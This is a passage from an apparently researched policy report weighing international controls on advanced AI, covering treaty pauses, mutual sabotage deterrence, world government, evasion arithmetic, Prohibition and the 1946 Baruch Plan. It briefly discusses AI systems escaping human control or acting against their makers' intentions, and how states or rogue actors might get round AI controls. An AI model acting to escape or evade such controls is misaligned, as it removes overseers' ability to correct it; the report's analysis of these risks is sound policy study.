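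In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind the leader but gets about 81 per cent of its early progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The leader has roughly that long to discover a breach and respond. However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so two years in, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.74 months.

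As warning time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. By Gan's calculation, after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, longer than either limit. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the results do not predict when a real treaty would fail, but they show how one could weaken without anyone breaking it. A world government could stop the accumulation of chips on its own authority, whereas the parties to a treaty would have to agree to do so.

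A treaty also leaves private offenders to national police forces, some of which are weak or corrupt. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, nevertheless rate the risk of misuse as low under an internationally enforced halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Their rating is reasonable for models that nobody has built yet, but a halt would do much less about copies of existing models that people had already downloaded.

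In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a voluntary halt unrealistic because armed forces want the hazardous abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They expect that each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on, and that a treaty would collapse without a threat of force. Barnett and Scher propose first building the means to monitor and stop AI development, an "Off Switch" that governments could use once they had the political will.

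Writing in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a coalition whose members would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders who try to build it. These measures could work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but they would be much less likely to work against China or the United States.

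A dominant superpower could use force without waiting for a coalition. In Barnett and Scher's "US National Project" scenario, the American government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low here too, because one project can apply safeguards centrally and keep its models from spreading. But they rate the risks of war, loss of control and lasting tyranny as high.

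Miotti describes a small example of this power from 2026. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos, and Anthropic had to disable both. One government could cut off users around the world without a treaty because the company was under its jurisdiction. It has no comparable control over a Chinese company or a model that people run on their own machines.

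Rival states are the main obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that China would spot a giant American project in the desert by satellite and act before it succeeded. The best reply to this objection is that a superpower with a large enough lead might finish before anybody could respond, but Gan's example gives the leader only six months. Withholding chips from a rival can lengthen the lead for a time, but it also encourages the rival to make its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was developing its own supply, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

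### Mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Rivals would have a motive to sabotage such a project whether they expected it to succeed and leave them at its owner's mercy or to escape everyone's control.

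Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, states would start by spying on a rival's AI project, then covertly sabotage its training, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed in the worst case by a wider conflict, but Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its data centres by putting them deep underground, because construction could take three to five times as long, which would leave rivals plenty of time for sabotage. They argue that these vulnerabilities already exist, so MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations.

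MAIM might stop a state from racing, but it would do little to stop a terrorist with a copied model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore combine it with a separate programme against "rogue actors", in which governments track AI chips, protect model weights from theft and have companies screen for malicious use. This programme has the same weakness as a treaty, because it depends on every government with chips or dangerous models doing its part.

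Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable, because a state's AI projects would need security good enough to keep criminals and terrorists out but poor enough for rival governments to see in and interfere. Such a middle level of security could exist, since a major intelligence agency has far more skill and money than a criminal gang, but it becomes harder to maintain as AI makes gangs better at hacking. The standoff also depends on frontier training requiring thousands of chips in places that spies can find.

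Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce that risk by having states agree in advance on what each stage of sabotage means, build large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake. These precautions are sensible, but they require much of the verification that MAIM was supposed to make less urgent.

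### Defence without a centre

Some writers would rather make attacks fail than stop people from obtaining dangerous technology. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, think centralised monitoring tends to lead to abuse, so they prefer a network of automated monitors that reveals nothing to any human unless somebody crosses a line everyone agreed on beforehand.

Such a network could form the basis of an "active shield" against biological weapons and, later, against weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Its machines would detect an attack and respond physically. They would also monitor one another and disable any that malfunctioned. The designers would publish their plans, and all parties would switch the system on at the same time.

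Peterson and colleagues say the shield would hold an effective monopoly of force. This comes close to Wendt's definition of a world state, with machines in place of officials. Their proposal leaves no central office for anyone to capture, but the shield would still be too powerful to resist.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a less sweeping approach, defensive acceleration. As Barnett and Scher describe it, societies would invest heavily in defence, which resembles the protective half of Bostrom's differential technological development. Better vaccines or more secure software could reduce the damage done by a state racing to build AI or a criminal with a forbidden model, though they would neither stop the state from racing nor catch the criminal. A country could start work on these defences without its rivals' consent, and they would keep working after somebody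 had evaded the rules.

Bostrom's objection that attack may stay easier than defence also applies here. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Barnett and Scher share the objection for biological weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that a new disease could spread before anyone developed a cure. They also point out that power and water systems often run outdated software for years because operators cannot shut them down to fix it.

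The reply is more persuasive for computers than for biology. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient. According to Peterson and colleagues, engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has invested trillions of dollars in insecure ones. They suggest letting secure systems grow alongside the old ones, as personal computers grew alongside mainframes, though they expect frightened organisations to spend more on familiar methods that do not work. Like Bostrom, they say that preventing biological attacks would take monitoring comparable to that of a pervasive surveillance state, but they would build the monitors very differently.

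### Getting to a world government

Even if a world government would work better than all these alternatives, somebody would have to create it. In 1950, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would go extinct, collapse into barbarism, or unite under a government with a monopoly of the major weapons before the end of the century. He wanted the English-speaking countries to form a military alliance, attract others with economic and military benefits and, once the alliance was strong enough, treat any great power that still refused to join as a public enemy. He did not expect friendly negotiation to unite the world, and he accepted that his plan could lead to war.

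None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of the century. Bostrom might call that luck, but it is a strong reason not to start a world war over a similar prediction about AI.

Hanson, who quotes Russell's essay at length in his Overcoming Bias post *Is World Government Inevitable?*, considers a world government very likely in the long run, partly because the idea is popular. In March 1951, 49 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government with control over all armed forces, including their own, while 36 per cent did not. Presumably far fewer would have accepted a particular foreign ruler. Hanson also cites the Chinese empire, which survived military and economic breakdowns partly because people kept believing that the whole civilised world should have one monarch.

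If Hanson is right about China, a bad world government could last as long as a good one. He concludes that people should not start one until they can coordinate well enough. Supporters of a world authority over AI might reply that dangerous systems could arrive before then.

Trying to establish a world government quickly could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that expected to be permanently subordinate to a new world government would have an even stronger reason to attack while it still could. If MAIM worked as intended, it would also deter any country from trying to found such a government by winning the AI race.

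The new rules could also speed up the race before they took effect. A freeze preserves whatever lead exists when it begins, so every state would want to be ahead on that date. Plan A leaves six years between the agreement and the pause. Limits that applied as soon as governments signed would avoid this rush, but only if the means of checking compliance already existed. That supports Barnett and Scher's case for building the monitoring first.

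### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The diplomacy of late 2026 produced talks, voluntary promises and rules with limited territorial reach. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit both countries to exchange views on risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but set no limit on what either country may build.

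On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a trust dilemma, such an exchange could help even though neither side can enforce anything. It would not deter a government that had already decided to cheat.

After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to always remain under human control. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. TechRadar's *Trump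 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement concerns the two countries' own armed forces and does not cover private misuse.

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

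Trump's own position was unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relays a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. But VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling the technology "almost completely good". If he meant it, the White House did not yet have the fear of disaster that could make a pause attractive in Roussel and colleagues' model.

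Other arrangements are voluntary or limited in reach. The White House accord with leading AI companies is voluntary, and so are the reviews of new models that Miotti says an executive order introduced. The European Union can fine companies under its AI Act, but only in connection with its own market. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum for governments to discuss AI, but neither can compel a state to do anything.

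Campaigners want much stricter rules. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Miotti notes that supporters of a prohibition range from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

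In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. In November, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of such systems and urged the industry to change course, but did not propose a ban. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Wang and called for an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China to make the halt international.

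## The objection that determined actors would get round the controls

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop training new frontier models, some people would refuse to obey. Long before today's AI existed, programmers argued that such people would get round any control on software, and several welcomed the prospect.

### From encryption to artificial intelligence

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), Timothy May predicted that encryption would let people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning one another's legal names. He expected governments to fight back by pointing to drug dealers, tax evaders and threats to national security. He granted that many of these fears would be valid, and that anonymous markets might even offer assassinations. But he thought that within ten years faster computers and networks would make the technology "essentially unstoppable". In 1992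 he read the manifesto aloud at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, privacy activists who wrote encryption software to keep governments out of people's affairs.

*A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (Hughes, 1993) argues that laws against encryption would fail because nobody can destroy published software or shut down a system that runs on enough machines in enough places, and because such laws stop at a nation's border. A world government would leave no border to escape across, but it could not recall a published file either.

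Hughes admitted that people have privacy only as far as others cooperate with them. An underground AI project would likewise need suppliers, colleagues and someone to house its machines, and any of these people might talk. The cypherpunks also had an easier case with encryption than their successors have with AI. An ordinary home computer could run the encryption programs that governments and programmers fought over in the 1990s, but training a frontier model takes an industrial site, and only the finished weights are software in Hughes's sense.

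The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a similar argument about AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines with greater than human intelligence within thirty years. He thought progress towards them would continue even if every government were terrified of the result, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against such advances would only ensure that somebody else made them first.

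Vinge's argument describes rival states well, since each fears losing a race, but it is less convincing against a world government. Anyone who broke that government's law would have to hide, so they could not openly sell the forbidden system or equip an army with it. Vinge did not explain why the advantage would still be worth the risk. The risk might be worth taking for some uses, since a thief can profit from a better hacking tool without advertising it.

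In 2000, two technologists argued over whether people should give up dangerous research altogether. One of them, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, a policy he called relinquishment. According to extracts on a University of Washington course page, he feared that individuals and small groups could use these technologies to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. Like Hughes, Joy believed that nobody can take back an idea once it is out. Hughes had concluded from this that governments should give up trying to control the idea, but Joy concluded that people should stop their research before they have it.

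In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that abandoning whole fields would push them underground, beyond the reach of ethics or regulation, and give terrorists and other irresponsible people a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also considered broad relinquishment impractical, because nanotechnology was the product of countless projects with different goals rather than one central effort. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, likewise dismissed global relinquishment as obviously unrealistic.

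Kurzweil supported some controls, although people often use his argument to oppose all of them. He favored "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. He and Joy agreed that some research was too dangerous to pursue but disagreed about how much.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, later surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They were mainly worried about systems that act against their makers' intentions, but a ban on dangerous systems faces the same enforcement problems whether it is meant to prevent accidents or misuse. They rejected relinquishment, or giving up AGI, because they knew of no similarly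 general, multi-use technology that people had successfully given up for good. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had cited China, which renounced seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan, which gave up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. If McKibben's history is right, though, both cases show that a country can hold back a useful technology for a very long time.

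Sotala and Yampolskiy generally supported regulation, partly because countries had successfully regulated many technologies and partly because an arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. But, like Bostrom, they worried about a single hold-out. They also doubted that rules would work if AI developers saw them as a nuisance and followed only the letter of the law.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, thought a global ban on AI was unfeasible under current conditions and would probably help only bad actors, but that a powerful global government could make one work. In their view, a United Nations agency strong enough to enforce a ban would amount to a world government for AI, with the power to use force. Their objection to a ban under current conditions is therefore also an argument for world government, provided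 that such a government could catch people who hide their work on AI.

### Who would try

Cypherpunks and open-source developers act mainly on principle, out of curiosity or for the respect of their peers. Few people can build a powerful model, but many can download and adapt one. Most of these people intend no harm, and they tend to work openly. May and Hughes, for example, both put their names and email addresses on their manifestos. This openness exposes such people to ordinary law, at least until they publish, because the authorities can find them, their employers and the websites that host their files.

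*Maybe A.I. Will Be a Threat—To Governments*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, expresses a milder form of the cypherpunks' hope. It suggests that AI may get around authoritarian censorship, particularly once good models can run on small devices. The argument relies on China having to admit foreign systems to keep up with the West. Chinese companies have since built strong models of their own, so the government has had more choice than the article suggested. Even so, many people would see evading a world government's AI rules as a defence of liberty, and some would help strangers do it without being paid.

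Profit-seeking criminals are numerous and can buy skills they lack. They do not need the newest model if an older one can write a convincing fraudulent email. Raising their costs or making their payments easier to trace can reduce their numbers, because they can make money in other ways. They are also the group most likely to sell forbidden access to someone more dangerous.

Terrorists who want mass death are much rarer, and punishment may not deter them. Most could not train a frontier model, though an organised cult such as Aum Shinrikyo could do more than a lone attacker. They therefore depend on models made by others, as Boko Haram's militants did when they used commercial chatbots. AI companies can hinder such terrorists by screening users, laboratory suppliers by checking customers, and police by using informers.

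A secret state programme is the best funded and best protected way to get round the controls. Only a limited number of states, or of rebellious regions under a world government, could run a large one, and they would want security or an advantage over their rivals. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller's view that AGI would be easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. They reply that cutting-edge research usually needs large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. The size of today's training sites supports their reply. Physical inspection and staff willing to report a state programme are therefore the best controls on it. Joy wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to expose violations even at great personal sacrifice.

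Finally, the authority's own employees could betray it for money, out of conviction or under blackmail. They would have passwords and would know what the inspectors check. If the authority employed 200,000 people and one in 10,000 was willing to sell a copy of a confiscated model, it would have 20 potential traitors. A larger authority might catch more criminals, but it would also have more potential traitors. Watching the public more closely would not stop them, so the authority would have to require two people to approve sensitive actions, keep records that no employee could alter, and let outsiders audit its work.

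### What the objection has to assume

The claim that determined people would get round the controls can mean at least four things, and each rests on different assumptions.

May and Hughes thought that controlling the technology was impossible. That is true only if people can make, store and use it without anything scarce or easy to see. Encryption nearly meets this condition, as does a copied set of model weights that runs on common hardware. Training a new frontier model does not, at least while it requires thousands of specialised chips. A government may also be able to keep most people from using a technology that it cannot eliminate, though May wrote as if such a technology could not be restricted.

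Others argue that the controls would fail in their purpose if even one actor got round them. This assumes that one actor could do vast and irreversible damage before anyone could respond. Bostrom assumes the same about the worst technologies, so a critic who accepts this has conceded much of the case for a world authority. The remaining dispute is whether any authority could be reliable enough.

Kurzweil argued that bans disarm the law-abiding and leave dangerous people with a monopoly. Suppose 1,000 honest laboratories and 10 malicious ones work on a technology, and a ban leaves 10 honest and 5 malicious ones. The malicious share rises from 1 per cent to 33 per cent, but the number of malicious laboratories halves. The ban makes the world more dangerous only if the 990 lost honest laboratories would have protected people more than the loss of five malicious ones does. That is plausible for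 vaccine research, but much less so for a company that was only making a chatbot more persuasive.

His argument also assumes that underground work would continue at its old pace. An underground group may owe much of its progress to copying open research, as the follower did in Gan's example, and it would then slow down if the leaders stopped publishing. But it is hard to write a ban narrow enough to spare the defenders. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, saw no clear line between AGI and ordinary software, and Joy thought verification became harder the more a forbidden activity resembled a legitimate one.

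The last form of the objection is that a world government could close every gap in its controls only by becoming a tyranny. Joy expected that verifying relinquishment would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, both online and in laboratories, and that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy. The philosopher Mark Walker, also cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, thought people would widely sabotage a surveillance system that invaded their privacy too much. This objection assumes that nearly every gap must be closed and that narrower measures, such as Kurzweil's, could not close enough of them.

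It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that control is impossible. If a tyranny could stop all misuse, control is possible, but only by doing terrible harm. If even a tyranny would fail, nobody could justify that harm by the protection it gave.

### The arithmetic of evasion

Suppose people make *N* independent attempts a year to do something forbidden, and each attempt evades the controls with probability *q*. All of them fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. The table gives this chance for a single year.

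| Share of attempts stopped | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year | 1,000 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 65 per cent | over 99.9 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

If there are 100 attempts a year to get round the controls, and the authority has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, at least one will probably succeed within the year. If the chance of stopping each attempt is 99.9 per cent, the risk that one succeeds is about 10 per cent over a year and 63 per cent over a decade. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over a century, the authority could let through only about one attempt in a million. No police force is known to be that effective against people who are trying to hide.

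The table also shows that cutting the number of attempts to a tenth reduces the risk about as much as cutting the share that get past the controls to a tenth. An authority that could not improve its inspections could therefore still reduce the risk by discouraging people from trying, though this would work better on criminals than on terrorists.

Controls that eventually fail still delay the first successful misuse. If there are *N* attempts a year and each has a probability *q* of succeeding, the first success takes 1/*q* attempts on average, or 1/(*Nq*) years. If 100 attempts a year all succeeded, the first would come within about four days. Stopping 99 per cent of them makes the average wait one year, and stopping 99.9 per cent makes it ten.

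These figures assume that the supply of attackers never runs out. If 1,000 people wanted to attack and the police jailed everyone who failed, each would get only one try. If the authority had a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one would ever succeed would be 63 per cent, instead of near certainty in the long run. New recruits would push the risk back up, particularly if harsh policing created them, as Ćirković fears.

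Real attempts are also rarely independent. At one extreme, all 100 attempts might rely on the same loophole, which has a 1 per cent chance of being open in any given year. The chance of at least one success that year is then 1 per cent instead of 63, but if the loophole is open, all 100 succeed. The average number of successes is one a year in both cases. For a plague that could kill billions after a single release, the shared loophole is much less dangerous than 100 separate chances. For fraud, the average loss is the same, but the losses are concentrated in rare, enormous outbreaks.

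The first person to obtain forbidden weights can copy them for everybody else, so one success raises the chance that later attempts will succeed. But terrorists depend on models that other people make, which gives the authority an advantage. If only 20 organisations could make a dangerous model, the authority might do better to watch those 20 than to look for thousands of people who would like to use it. It would lose that advantage once somebody published or leaked the weights.

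The chance of at least one success matters much less when each success does limited harm. Suppose thieves attempt 100 frauds a year, each for $10 million. Without controls they would take $1 billion a year. If the authority stopped 99 per cent of the frauds, an average of one a year would still succeed and cost $10 million, but hardly anybody would call the policy a failure.

Delay is most valuable if defenders use the time to improve their defences. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and the authority stops 99.9 per cent of them in the first year. If better vaccines or software then halve the share that succeed each year, the expected number of successes is 0.1 in the first year and 0.05 in the second, and the total never exceeds 0.2. The chance that any attempt ever succeeds is about 18 per cent. If attackers improved faster and the share doubled each year instead, the chance of at least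 one success would reach about 78 per cent after four years.

Kurzweil was optimistic that defences would improve faster than threats. He pointed to computer viruses, which people had once feared would destroy computer networks. Defences developed in response, and he estimated, without giving a calculation, that the damage was less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and communication links. He accepted that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill on a large scale. They probably would, but even an intense response might come too late if it began after the first release.

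### What Prohibition did to drinking

During Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks. Bootleggers evaded the ban, but that does not show how much people drank. Yet many people remember Prohibition as proof that a ban is useless if determined people can evade it.

The government could no longer measure legal sales, so economists have had to estimate consumption indirectly. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to about 60 to 70 per cent over the next several years. Drinking was therefore still down by roughly a third after the illegal trade was established, even though people broke the ban every day.

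The ban may not have caused all of that fall. The Conversation reports that consumption had already dropped sharply by 1916, as local dry laws and the movement for Prohibition spread. An analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute says drinking had been declining since 1910 and was lowest during the depression of 1921. It cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that purchases in 1927–30 were only about 20 per cent below those of 1911–14.

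Miron later became more sceptical. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concluded that the ban had only a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. Miron suggested that alcohol may have become more attractive because it was forbidden, or that illegal sellers kept prices down because they paid no taxes and could evade regulations cheaply. But *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease often caused by heavy drinking, by about 10 to 20 per cent, while state prohibitions had made little difference.

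The evidence from after repeal is also hard to interpret. Miron and Zwiebel found that alcohol consumption just after repeal was almost the same as in the last years of Prohibition, and returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level only later. The law may have stopped restraining people by 1933, or it may have changed habits that took years to change back.

These studies are evidence against the claim that a ban is always useless if some people evade it, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain. Even a smaller reduction in drinking can save lives, because the harm grows with the amount people drink. The studies don't settle whether the benefit justified the crime and corruption.

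At its most effective, Prohibition cut drinking to about 30 per cent of its earlier level. A control that worked only that well would not prevent a plague. If there were 100 attempts a year to release a deadly virus and the control let through 30 per cent of them, the first success would come on about the twelfth day of the year instead of the fourth.

Alcohol was also unusually hard to ban. Millions of people wanted it, they could make it at home from common ingredients, and neighbouring countries still produced it legally. Few people want to cause mass death, and a world government would have no neighbours. But running a copied model on a private computer is much more like home brewing than training a new model is. The rebound in drinking also suggests that the early results of an AI ban might not last once suppliers learned to work around it.

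### When a partial ban helps

A partial ban is most useful against harm that accumulates over many separate crimes, such as fraud and routine hacking. Each crime it prevents spares a victim, so the ban is worth having if enforcement costs less than the harm it prevents.

If one person could cause a catastrophe, a partial ban would help mainly by delaying it. For the delay to help prevent the catastrophe, the ban must slow attackers more than defenders, and someone must use the time to develop vaccines, safer software or better detection. A temporary ban on a new biological technique might meet both conditions if only a few laboratories could use the technique and vaccine teams were exempt.

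A ban can also make matters worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that if AI promises a great economic and military advantage, limits on research in some countries may encourage other countries to develop it faster. Within a single country, a broad rule could move work from companies that regulators can inspect to groups they don't know about. If the weights of a dangerous model are already public, a ban on possessing them would deter a university that wanted to study the model's weaknesses much more than a terrorist who had a copy.

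## What the control of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons shows

Weapons of mass destruction are a fairer test than Prohibition of whether governments can keep a dangerous technology from people who want it, because a nuclear bomb, unlike alcohol, can't be made in a kitchen. They also prompted the most serious attempt to create a single world authority over a technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed handing the dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international agency.

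### The agency that would have owned the uranium

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. The consultants first looked for a workable system of inspection, but within two months they unanimously rejected any plan that relied on inspection alone (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

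Their main reason was political. As long as each country ran its own nuclear industry, rivals would suspect one another of preparing a bomb, and that would give them a reason to cheat. The suspicion would be hard to dispel, because civilian and military nuclear work are nearly identical for much of the process. The consultants also expected human problems. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and so many prying foreigners would cause friction. Good scientists would not want such dreary work. Barnard and colleagues also warned that inspectors who did no research of their own could not recognise a new kind of factory.

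*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which Atomic Archive reproduces in part, proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own and run dangerous atomic operations itself. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and all the plants that could make bomb material. It would also study atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger. Governments, universities and companies could still run small research reactors and, later, power stations, using fuel leased from the Authority.

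Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anybody else's mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The consultants believed that a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

The scheme depended on uranium. Barnard and colleagues remarked that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Bostrom later imagined a similar situation, in which a bomb could be made of glass and metal. Rich deposits of uranium and thorium occurred in relatively few places compared with oil, according to another chapter on Atomic Archive.

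The consultants mistakenly expected the Authority to lease out "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Such fuel is not technically possible, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the 1946 negotiations written for its lessons about AI. An AI authority that wanted to share a model's benefits without its dangers would need something similar, but users can remove the safeguards on open-weight models.

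### Punishment without a veto

President Harry Truman would not give up American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. He chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch revised the plan to leave more of the mining and refining to private industry and to make enforcement much tougher.

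In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch called for fixed penalties for illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. He also suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals on the principles of the Nuremberg trials. The plan would have come close to world government, as this report defines it, for one technology, because its rules would have bound people as well as states.

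Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the nuclear rules. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Delegates applauded, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

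Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth arguing over, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Even if Baruch had won the argument about voting, the only way to punish the Soviet Union would have been for other states to attack it. The same would be true of an AI authority that could outvote China or the United States but had no force capable of coercing either.

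### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that all states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. National courts would punish violators, and the Security Council veto would remain. The plan would have disarmed the United States before any system of control had been shown to work.

Baruch's plan put most of the early risk on the Soviet Union. One of the first steps would have been a survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium reserves. He said his government was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. If the United States had then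 withdrawn, it would have kept the information, which could have helped it bomb Soviet facilities.

In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, after the Americans criticised Soviet plans for lacking them. He may have wanted only to look reasonable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

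In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. By early 1947 the plan had failed, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence officers.

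Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his country's survival. They suggest that success would have needed a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength on both sides, or an American attack that crippled the Soviet programme. They caution that this is a single case, but it is the most relevant one available, and it gives little reason to hope that rivals will agree to a world authority over AI while one of them is ahead.

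The episode is also somewhat encouraging, because within a year of Hiroshima an idea that would normally have seemed naive was the official policy of the world's most powerful country. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the spectacular danger of the bomb and to a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics. An AI catastrophe might have a similar effect, though the support of 1946 was shallow and disappeared quickly.

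The United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952, and a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post by Signore Galilei on the lessons for AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### Nine nuclear states and no known private bomb

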